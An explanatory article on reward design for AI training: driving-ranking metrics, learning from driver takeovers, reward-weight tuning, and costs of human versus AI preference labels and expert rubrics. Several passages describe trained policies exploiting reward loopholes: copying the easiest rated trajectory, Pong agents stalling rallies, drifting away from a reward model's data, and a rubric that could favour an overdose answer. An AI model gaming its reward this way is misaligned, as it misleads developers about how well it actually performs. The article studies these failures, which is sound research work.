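Among 19 systems submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard, a smaller average distance was only loosely associated with a higher RFS. WayNet, for example, had one of the smallest distances but a much lower RFS than most of the others. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that distance measures alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

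Waymo objects to using PDMS, the score built from collisions, road departures, progress and comfort, in emergencies. Someone has to label the positions and later movements of everything on the road to calculate collisions, which is impractical for a flock of birds. PDMS also penalises a car heavily for leaving the road, even when this is the best way to avoid a crash, and rewards comfort even when the car may need to brake as hard as it can.

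Other evidence is more favourable to PDMS. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight systems' scores on fixed recordings with how well they drove in a simulator. PDMS had a correlation of 0.90 with simulated driving, while distance from the recorded path had no reliable relationship with it. PDMS therefore seems a good guide except where the surrounding traffic can't be labelled, which is where Waymo's objections matter most.

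Waymo's own test of RFS was weaker. Waymo made three changes to a simple driving model that should help in rare situations, such as adding more cameras, and the score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This shows that RFS moves in the expected direction when a model improves, but not that a car with a higher score would have fewer crashes.

### Where the effort goes

Most of the work comes before anyone rates a trajectory. Waymo's automatic search of one set of driving logs kept 6,888 of 6.39 million miles, or 0.1 per cent. The search used existing labels for road users and maps, and Google's Gemini model to look for unusual objects. Human reviewers then kept about 30 per cent of what the search found, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03 per cent of the total.

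The released ratings cover 1,437 trajectories, three for each of the 479 segments in the validation set. The 2,037 training segments have no ratings. Waymo keeps the ratings for another 1,505 segments, about three quarters of all the rated segments, secret so that it can test other people's systems. Other developers can use the released ratings without paying for a fleet, a search or raters.

### Training on a few hundred rated scenes

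*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used the ratings to train a three-billion-parameter driving model. The model first learned to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare situations from Waymo. It then trained with GRPO for 2,000 steps, with RFS and correct formatting as the reward. This stage took 12 hours on four GPUs and raised the score on Waymo's secret test from 7.91 to 7.99, a score that won first place in the company's 2025 challenge.

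The gain of 0.08 is small, equivalent to about one fewer minor fault in every 12 scenes, but it required no new human work. The formula scored at least 64,000 attempts during training using only the 1,437 existing ratings.

Later systems gained more, or used fewer ratings.

| System | Rated segments used in training | RFS before | RFS after | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 479 | 7.91 | 7.99 | Waymo's secret test |
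| DriveMA, two billion parameters | 479 | 7.89 | 8.06 | Waymo's secret test |
| DIAL | 338 | 7.70 | 8.21 | 100 other rated segments |
| Q-adaptive guidance | 120 | 8.24 | 8.30 | 358 other rated segments |

The scores are comparable only between systems tested on the same segments. The trajectories that the recorded cars followed score 8.13 on the validation set.

DriveMA outputs a decision, such as slowing down, before it plans a trajectory. Training it with RFS as the only reward raised its RFS to 8.01 but reduced agreement between its decisions and trajectories from 91.3 to 88.5 per cent (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *DriveMA*). Adding rewards for choosing the right decision and for carrying it out raised agreement to 98.8 per cent and RFS to 8.06.

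*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) describes the last system in the table. Seo and Joa left an existing driving model unchanged and trained a small controller to set how strongly the model's written reasoning influences its plan. In October 2026, this system had the highest published score on Waymo's secret test, 8.135.

According to Waymo, reinforcement learning helped Poutine more than it helped a similar system, AutoVLA, mainly because AutoVLA's reward was based on distance from the recorded path. This accounts for only a small part of the gap between their final scores, because Poutine had already reached 7.91 before it trained on any ratings, and AutoVLA scored 7.56. Waymo also points to differences in the two systems' driving data and in the written reasoning they learned from.

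Ratings also help little if a policy's attempts are too similar. A model trained on one recorded path per scene tends to produce small variations on that path, which may all fall within the same tolerance and earn the same reward. To get more varied attempts, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, made their system, DIAL, attempt each scene twice with each of eight intentions, such as braking, turning left or changing lanes. DIAL gained 0.52 points on the 100 segments kept for testing, while four other systems trained on the same ratings gained between 0.04 and 0.32.

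DIAL's score rose by 1.26 points over all 438 segments, including the 338 used for training, but by only 0.52 on the 100 test segments, so much of what it learned was specific to the training scenes. The 0.52 gain is also somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues report the version of the policy that did best on those test segments.

### Perfect scores for bad driving

RFS looks at only two moments, so a policy can wander between them without losing reward. It also takes the best match among the three rated trajectories, so a policy can learn to copy whichever good one is easiest. Lu and colleagues changed the training reward to prevent both. Their version checks the position every second and adds up the scores from all three rated trajectories, with weights that depend only on the ratings:

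weight of a trajectory = e^(τ × its rating) / the sum of e^(τ × rating) over all three

The constant τ controls how strongly the best trajectory dominates. If τ is 1 and the ratings are 10, 7 and 4, the weights are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. If the three trajectories are far apart, copying the best then earns about 9.5, while copying the second earns about 0.3 instead of the 7 it would earn under the original formula. The change removes a loophole, but a large τ also removes most of the credit for acceptable alternatives, which RFS was meant to recognise.

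Neither change helps if the rating is wrong. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) describes a scene in which the raters gave a 10 to a trajectory that does not yield to a cyclist, although the recorded driver clearly yielded. A planner that also failed to yield received a perfect score. In another scene, a planned trajectory headed for the edge of the road but stayed close enough to a rated one to score 10.

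The second error resembles that of the answer checker that accepted approximately correct sums. Any trajectory within the tolerance gets the full reward, so training doesn't favour greater precision. An error of one metre to the side matters little on an empty road but can determine whether a car hits a cyclist.

### Learning from takeovers

Drivers who supervise an automated car judge it whenever they take control. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used such takeovers to improve a driving system already running on production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars automatically saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. Removing faulty recordings left 11,162 takeovers, or about 186 hours of driving. About 36 per cent of the takeovers involved navigation, 34 per cent lane changes and 22 per cent avoiding obstacles.

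A takeover is an imperfect label because drivers sometimes intervene when the car's plan was reasonable. They may also intervene too late, and a system that copies the recorded drive then learns to brake too late. A takeover shows that the driver objected but not what the car should have done a few seconds earlier.

Ren and colleagues trained a second network, the scorer, to compare possible trajectories for the same moment. The driving system proposes 32 six-second plans, and the researchers add three randomly altered copies of each. They also add five versions of the recorded drive in which the human correction starts between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier.

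The scorer learns from two losses, which are quantities that training tries to lower. One teaches it to prefer the candidate closest to the recorded drive. This loss counts fully in normal driving but has only a tenth of the weight in the six seconds before a takeover. The other applies only in those six seconds and treats the recorded trajectory as a negative example:

loss = ln(1 + e^(s − a))

Here s is the score the scorer gives the recorded trajectory, and a is an average of its scores for the alternatives, weighted toward the high ones. The loss is 2.13 if the recorded trajectory scores 2 points above that average and 0.13 if it scores 2 points below. Training therefore lowers the recorded trajectory's score relative to the alternatives, and nobody has to decide which alternative is best.

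The negative example includes some human driving. If it starts one second before a takeover, its six seconds contain one second of automated driving and five of the driver's correction, and the loss penalises all six together. This makes sense if the correction came too late, but if the takeover was unnecessary, the loss penalises driving that was fine throughout.

To limit the damage, the researchers replace a recorded trajectory only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if another candidate scores at least 0.1 higher. In a sample of the training data, this replaced 34 per cent of the trajectories in that period. The researchers then train the driving system to imitate the resulting set, so they use the scorer to select examples rather than to supply a reward for reinforcement learning.

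They tested the result in 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers, in which the simulated car followed its own plans.

| System | Scenes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Original system | 70.9% |
| Trained to copy the recorded drives | 75.3% |
| Trained directly to raise the scorer's score | 77.3% |
| Trained to copy the drives with the scorer's replacements | 81.6% |

The third method uses the scorer as a reward function. Ren and colleagues suspect that this method did worse because the system began to produce trajectories unlike those the scorer was trained on, a familiar problem with reward models.

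With only the three smallest shifts in the timing of the corrections, of up to 1.5 seconds, the success rate was 75.9 per cent, hardly better than copying the drives unchanged. Adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.5 per cent. This may be because drivers often intervene about two seconds late, but part of such a large jump could also be chance.

The test was also limited because the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react. The success criteria included avoiding collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs, but Ren and colleagues do not mention checking whether the car followed its route, although navigation was the most common reason for a takeover.

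Takeover labels need no paid annotators, but someone has to watch the road for every kilometre. Each useful label also comes from a moment when the car may have been about to make a mistake in real traffic.

### Checking a reward function against human rankings

Human judgements can also help a designer choose the weights in a hand-written reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how often a reward function and a person prefer the same trajectory in a pair. If P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree, then without ties

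TAC = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

A reward function that agrees with an expert on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on the other 3 has a TAC of (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. The TAC ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Calculating the TAC requires no training run, so a designer can check new weights immediately.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the measure and tested it with 11 people, who chose between finished reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty game that Booth and colleagues used. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners the harder task of setting eight reward weights to make a simulated spacecraft land between two flags. All 11 saw an expert's preferences on 15 pairs of video clips and the return that their current weights gave to each clip. Six also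 saw the TAC.

Policies trained with these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The group with TAC also reported about 30 per cent less mental workload, but still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

Individual results differed widely from the averages. Without TAC, four people's rewards never led to a landing on the pad, while the fifth person's did 99 per cent of the time. A higher TAC did not guarantee a better policy. One reward with a TAC of 0.68 had a success rate of zero, while another with a TAC of 0.62 led to success every time.

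One participant's reward gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It had a respectable TAC of 0.73, but the policy trained on it landed on the pad only 17 per cent of the time. TAC measures only whether a reward ranks finished attempts correctly, so it doesn't show whether a policy can learn from a reward this sparse.

### Learning racing styles from comparisons

Muslimani and colleagues also let a program find the weights. Their method, Soft-TAC, replaces the count of agreements with a smooth curve, so that training can improve the weights gradually. For each pair, the loss is

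1 − tanh(return of the preferred trajectory − return of the other)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. If the reward function strongly contradicts a label, changing the weights slightly hardly affects the loss, so that label has little effect on training. With the standard loss for preference labels, such pairs still affect the weights strongly. Soft-TAC is therefore less affected by mistaken labels, but a correct label could also have little effect if the reward function strongly contradicts it at first.

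They tested both losses in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. To teach fast driving, they had a program rank 56 solo drives by lap time and used the rankings to learn a single weight, for progress along the track. The standard loss set this weight to 0.5 and Soft-TAC set it to 7. Policies trained with the Soft-TAC reward had an average best lap of 270.7 seconds, versus 277.7 for the standard loss and 276.0 for the game's usual reward. Because no person judged the drives, the experiment tests how well the method learns from rankings, not how well it captures human taste.

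For aggressive and timid driving, experts watched videos of races and ranked them. Their rankings of 79 drives provided 118 comparisons, from which the program learned two weights.

| Reward | Points for overtaking | Penalty for collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, learned with Soft-TAC | 2.7 | almost 0 |
| Timid, learned with Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 |

The aggressive policy collided and left the track more often than one trained on the usual reward, but it did not finish in a significantly better position. The timid policy had fewer collisions, attempted fewer overtakes and finished further back. This small number of comparisons was enough because the designers had already written the rest of the reward by hand, and the experts' rankings were needed only to set how much overtaking and collisions should count.

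## Paying people or models for preference labels

Unlike the designers of the Gran Turismo rewards, designers of language models often have no hand-written formula, and training needs a score for every attempt. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to correct or withdraw its false claims. Each training step produced 32,768 attempts, so the first 300 steps needed about 9.8 million scores.

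| Who or what scores the attempts | Price per judgement | Cost of 9.8 million judgements |
|---|---|---|
| People | $1.30 | $12.8 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | $0.035 | $344,064 |
| Probes that read Gemma's internal features | $0.0004 | $3,818 |

The first row uses $1.30, a recent estimate of the cost of one human preference label. Checking a factual claim usually takes longer than choosing the better of two answers, so human checking would probably cost more. At one minute per judgement, it would also occupy about 80 people full time for a year. Prasad and colleagues estimated the other two totals. Their figure for Gemini is also too low, because it includes the search fee of $35 per thousand requests but not the cost of the text that Gemini reads and writes.

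A probe is a small network that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text. These numbers often indicate whether a claim is true, even when the model's written answer is wrong. Gemini graded a limited set of corrections and withdrawals, and the probes learned to predict its grades. The $3,818 covers 128 graphics processors for 12.4 hours but not Gemini's original grading. But a cheap scorer is not always good enough. In an earlier version of the project, a policy made more false claims after it was trained on Gemma's own written verdicts.

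The researchers ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy could not escape detection by changing its internal features. The finished system, which also uses probes to flag doubtful claims and choose the best of 32 corrections, made 58 per cent fewer false claims. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made the model more careful afterwards. Gemini graded both the training examples and the final results, so a consistent grading error could have gone unnoticed, although the researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand.

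### How a reward model spreads the cost

A reward model trained on preference labels also turns a few expensive judgements into many cheap ones. For each label, it gives a score to both of the answers that a person compared. If the preferred answer scores r₁ and the other scores r₂, the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Training lowers the loss

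loss = −ln P

If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, most strongly when the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other.

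The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. This does not matter for GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task.

Suppose a developer buys 50,000 labels at $1.30 each, or $65,000 in total. If the reward model then scores 9.8 million attempts, the labels cost about two thirds of a cent per attempt, plus the computing time to run the model. This saves money only if the reward model stays accurate on attempts that no person has compared.

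### From video clips to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this approach could train large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. With about 700 comparisons per task, most of the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's real reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results. The researchers also taught a robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

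At the US minimum wage, 5,000 of these labels cost about $36, or less than a cent each. Computing for an Atari run cost about $25, so the labels were no longer the main obstacle. Labels for language models cost more because comparing two long answers takes much longer than comparing two short clips.

The researchers had to keep collecting labels throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

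In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. Forty contractors supplied the labels, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the full set contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The policy then trained on 31,000 prompts without further human labels.

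The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the labels reflect the preferences of mostly their contractors and researchers, not people in general.

According to the blog post *The Economics of Alignment*, Meta collected about a million preference pairs for Llama 2 (2023), at an estimated cost of $300,000 to $670,000. Lambert notes that Meta collected the data in 14 stages. Developers generally want labels on answers from the model they are currently training, or a closely related one, so they have to buy new labels as the model changes.

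Lambert describes a fairly small contract for preference labels, which might cost about $500,000 and deliver labels in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer discards more of the early batches, while the two sides are still working out the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If it doesn't, the developer must still keep collecting labels under the contract. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data they never used in a finished model.

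### Asking a model which answer is better

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, was the first documented large-scale use of a language model to label preferences. The model compared pairs of answers according to written principles, such as whether an answer encourages violence. Anthropic trained its reward model on both these labels and human ones, and did not compare the two kinds.

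Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and model preference labels at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used human-labelled datasets, with 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs each for helpful and harmless conversation, and had a large version of PaLM 2 label the same pairs. They then trained a policy on each set of labels and asked people to judge the results.

| Task | How people judged the policy | Trained with human labels | Trained with AI labels |
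|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the starting policy | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | Preferred to the starting policy | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | Responses rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. In the third row, 64 per cent of the starting policy's responses were harmless.

The AI labels did this well even though the reward models trained on them predicted people's choices less accurately. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels agreed with people 74 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the one trained on human labels. On helpfulness, the figures were 68 and 76 per cent. A developer who compared the labels only by reward model accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the human labels would train a better policy.

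Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label costs $0.67 and an AI label costs $0.06. At those prices, labeling the 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with a model. Combining the two kinds of label did no better than using human labels alone.

The AI labels also depended on the order of the two answers. When the researchers swapped the answers, the large PaLM 2 picked the same position 18 per cent of the time, and the smallest version did so 56 per cent of the time. They therefore asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

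In another experiment, the smallest PaLM 2 model replaced the reward model, scoring each attempt from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60 per cent of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same PaLM 2 model's comparisons. With direct scoring, no reward model can become outdated as the policy changes, but the developer has to run the scoring model on every attempt.

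The price gap has since grown. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Buying more human labels should therefore average out many of their errors, but more labels from the same model will repeat its biases. Leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as an advantage over competitors.

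### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of labels, but a developer with a fixed budget can buy many more AI labels than human ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of label at equal cost. It covers two tasks, helpful conversation and summarizing Reddit posts, and three models with seven or eight billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5).

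The human data came from existing collections, and the researchers priced it at $1.30 per pair. For the synthetic data, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote conversations or posts using randomly chosen personas, then wrote two candidate responses to each. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two responses 32 times, and the majority choice became the label. At commercial rates, each synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries.

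The voting accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness set. On average, 92 per cent of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority, so fewer votes would probably produce similar labels for much less money.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
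| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Each model was trained first to imitate the preferred responses and then with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses the pairwise loss without a reward model, replacing each response's score with how much more likely the policy has become to write that response since DPO began. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared the trained model's response to each of 2,048 test prompts with a reference response. The win rate is the share of prompts for which gpt-oss-20b chose the trained model's response.

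Most of the improvement in helpfulness from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off. When the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate fell from 88 to 79 per cent, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent.

HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness datasets, hardly improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. With $13,000 worth of it, Llama and Qwen did better than with any amount of synthetic data tested, but Olmo did not. The researchers tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have matched synthetic data at well below $13,000.

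On summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 72 per cent with synthetic data and 59 per cent with $13,000 of human data. Qwen, the only one of the three models that could already summarise fairly well, at first got worse with human data.

| Human summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
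| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can damage a model's existing ability before there is enough data to improve it. Even with 12,000 pairs, Qwen still performed worse than it did with a few hundred dollars of synthetic data.

The tasks may differ partly because of who wrote the responses. The human summary dataset dates from 2020, five years before HelpSteer3, and its labellers often compared summaries by language models of that time. A person can pick the better of two weak summaries, but the policy still learns to imitate a weak one. When Lee and colleagues changed only the labels, not the summaries, human and AI labels worked equally well, which suggests that the gap on summaries has more to do with the responses than with the labellers.

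Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and synthetic pairs, spending between 1 and 5 per cent on synthetic ones. The mixture nearly always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that 5 per cent of the money buys about 64,000 for helpfulness, while the rest buys 9,500 human pairs. With the mixtures, Llama's summaries won between 52 and 56 per cent of comparisons, fewer than with either source alone. However, the researchers did not consider which pairs most needed a human label when they made the mixtures.

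### Prices, judges and datasets

The $1.30 price comes from a 2022 Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for between 39,000 and 45,000 conversations in which they tried to provoke harmful answers. That work is different from comparing two answers, and $1.30 is not what anyone paid for the human datasets in the study. Banerjee and colleagues reached the same conclusions with prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but other published prices vary much more.

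| Source of the price | Price per human label | Cost of 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech labels for TikTok comments | $0.083 | $830 |
| Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $6,700 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | $13,000 |
| Lambert's upper figure | over $10 | over $100,000 |

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives the lowest price for human labels. At that price, human data would become competitive on helpfulness for less than $1,000. But the price is for labelling short comments, which is much quicker than comparing two long answers. Examples in HelpSteer3 average more than 1,000 tokens, so the true price is probably much higher. On summaries, a lower price would not have made human data competitive, because human data performed worse at every quantity tested.

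The choice of judge is a more serious concern, because a language model might favour policies trained on another language model's labels. To check, two of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72 and 76 per cent of the time, and they agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78 and 66 per cent of the time, and they agreed with each other 60 per cent of the time. With only 50 comparisons, each figure could easily be off by 12 percentage points. Agreement rates also don't show whether the judge's mistakes favour one kind of training data.

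The judge's instructions for summaries put conciseness and clean formatting ahead of coverage. This may have helped the models trained on synthetic data, whose summaries averaged 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. But it can't fully explain the gap, because models trained on the mixture wrote even shorter summaries, averaging 37 tokens, and did worse.

Human datasets also differed greatly in quality. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) made all three models worse. Its creators inferred preferences from the scores of Reddit comments instead of hiring labellers, and those scores can reflect how funny or visible a comment is as well as how useful. Anthropic's helpfulness data did better than SHP but worse than HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from the same source as Anthropic's data. That result is uncertain because an appendix to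 the paper lists Anthropic's data as used only for testing and as a template for the synthetic data.

A larger, stronger model than the eight-billion-parameter one that wrote the synthetic responses might also raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping. Because the experiments used DPO, they don't show which labels produce the more reliable reward model. In reinforcement learning, a policy may train against a reward model for millions of attempts, so a consistent bias in the labels could do much more damage than it did here.

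The result for small budgets is the most reliable. A few hundred human-labeled pairs barely improved any of the models, and even at half the price, $1,000 would buy fewer than 2,000. The claim that synthetic data produces better summaries than human data is weaker, because it depends on an old dataset and on the judge's instructions.

### Using human labels to guide machine labelling

A developer can also choose which comparisons to send to people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method for doing this that Miranda and colleagues introduced in 2025. HyPER predicts how well a reward model would do under different ways of dividing the labelling between people and a model, then picks one. Miranda and colleagues tested the reward models in isolation and used them to choose among finished answers, but did not train a policy with them.

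In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and model labelling on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and tried to keep only those with reliable labels. People carefully checked a small set of pairs. Language models then labelled many more, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels and tested it on the human ones.

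The test results determined which pairs to label next. For each human-checked pair that the reward model got wrong, the system looked up eight similar pairs. For each one it got right, the number was

8 × (1 − p), rounded up

where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice. If p was 0.6, the system looked up four similar pairs, and if it was 0.95, only one. Most new labels therefore went to the kinds of comparison that the reward model found hardest.

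After eight rounds and about one million pairs, the process continued without people. Two reward models, one of them trained only on human-checked pairs, helped filter the remaining data, and language models relabelled doubtful cases. This left 26 million pairs. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 points on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

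Liu and colleagues tested how much people contributed to the first round. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score 0.9 points above what they achieved alone. These scores measure how well a reward model picks the better answer. The Google experiments showed that a reward model that is better at this does not always train a better policy.

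The benefit of human labelling also depended on what the annotators had to work with. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding a language model's notes on what a good answer needed increased the gain to 1.1 points. With search engines and other language models to help them check facts and run code, the gain was 3.2 points. Liu and colleagues do not report the cost of these labels, but an annotator who looks up facts and tests code will label fewer pairs an hour than one who only reads the two answers.

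## Paying experts to write tasks, rubrics and graders

AI laboratories now buy large numbers of tasks that come with their own graders. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, describe a task as a prompt together with a grader that scores how well an attempt met the objective. The grader can score any number of attempts, whereas a developer who relies on preference labels has to buy a new one for each pair of answers.

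| Task | How the grader scores an attempt |
|---|---|
| Fix a bug in a program | Runs the program's tests |
| Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb | Checks the final answer |
| Make a pivot table in a copy of Excel | Compares the table with a reference solution |
| Answer a medical question | A language model applies a rubric |

The copied website or spreadsheet program is the environment, which determines what actions the model can take and what effects they have. Suppliers often sell tasks and environments together.

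### From an expert's judgement to a reward

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the investment company Vanguard turned about 100 expert judgements into a reward. The team's policy rewrites a user's question as a search query, and a fixed search program then retrieves documents.

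Experts looked at about 100 questions with their rewrites and gave each rewrite 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the retrieved documents answered the question. They also explained why, by considering whether the rewrite kept the user's intent, kept important names and numbers, was specific enough and was well formed. The team made these four considerations the criteria of a rubric. A language model scores each criterion from 0 to 2, and the rubric score is

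w₁ × s₁/2 + w₂ × s₂/2 + w₃ × s₃/2 + w₄ × s₄/2

Here, s is the score for a criterion and w is its weight, which the experts helped set. The weights add up to 1. Before training, the team checked that the model's scores separated good rewrites from bad ones and ranked them as the experts had.

Suppose all four weights are 0.25. A rewrite that scores 2, 1, 1 and 2 earns 0.75, and one that scores 1, 0, 1 and 2 earns 0.5. If neither finds the right document, a reward for search success alone gives both 0, and GRPO learns nothing from them. With the rubric, training favours the first rewrite.

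The full reward combined the rubric score with a program's measure of the search results. It gave attempts within the same group different scores in 44 per cent of groups, compared with 6.5 per cent for a right-or-wrong reward. The policy made eight attempts at each of about 79,000 questions, so a rubric based on 100 judgements helped score about 632,000 attempts. Search results were up to 6 per cent better than with right-or-wrong rewards.

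However, the experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, and the program computed its part of the reward by looking for those answers in the retrieved documents. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method works when only an expert can tell a good result from a bad one, which is the case that matters for Vanguard.

### When a dangerous answer scores higher

Many rubrics are written for only one question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a question about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends only about 150 units in the first four hours. GPT-4o wrote the rubric from that reference answer.

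In one version of their method, a language model decides whether an attempt meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The table applies this to two invented answers. One works through the formula carefully and recommends giving all 780 units, with no warning. The other just says to give 150 units at first because rapid correction is dangerous.

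| Criterion | Weight | Detailed answer, 780 units | Brief answer, 150 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
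| Says that the acidity is severe | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Does not recommend the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The brief answer scores 2.6 out of 5.3, or 0.49. The dangerous one scores 0.38 if the judge is strict about the criterion it half meets, but 0.51 if the judge is lenient. One lenient judgement is therefore enough to make training favour an overdose. As with driving rewards that add up progress and collisions, enough minor merits can outweigh a serious fault.

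Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. This generally worked better, perhaps because the judge could treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying. But a single score doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria.

### Rubrics written by doctors and by models

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether experts need to write the rubrics themselves, using HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of the conversations with several rewards, then tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' rubrics to score it.

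| Reward during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Judge gives 1 to 10 with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge gives 1 to 10 after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

All the rubrics did much better than an unguided score. The physicians' rubrics and those written from reference answers did about equally well. The 1.1-point gap between them means little, since what appears to be the same setup as the last row scored 37.2 per cent elsewhere in the paper. A laboratory might therefore pay experts for good answers and let a model write the rubrics. It would still need the experts, because rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers did hardly better than showing the judge the reference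 answer alone.

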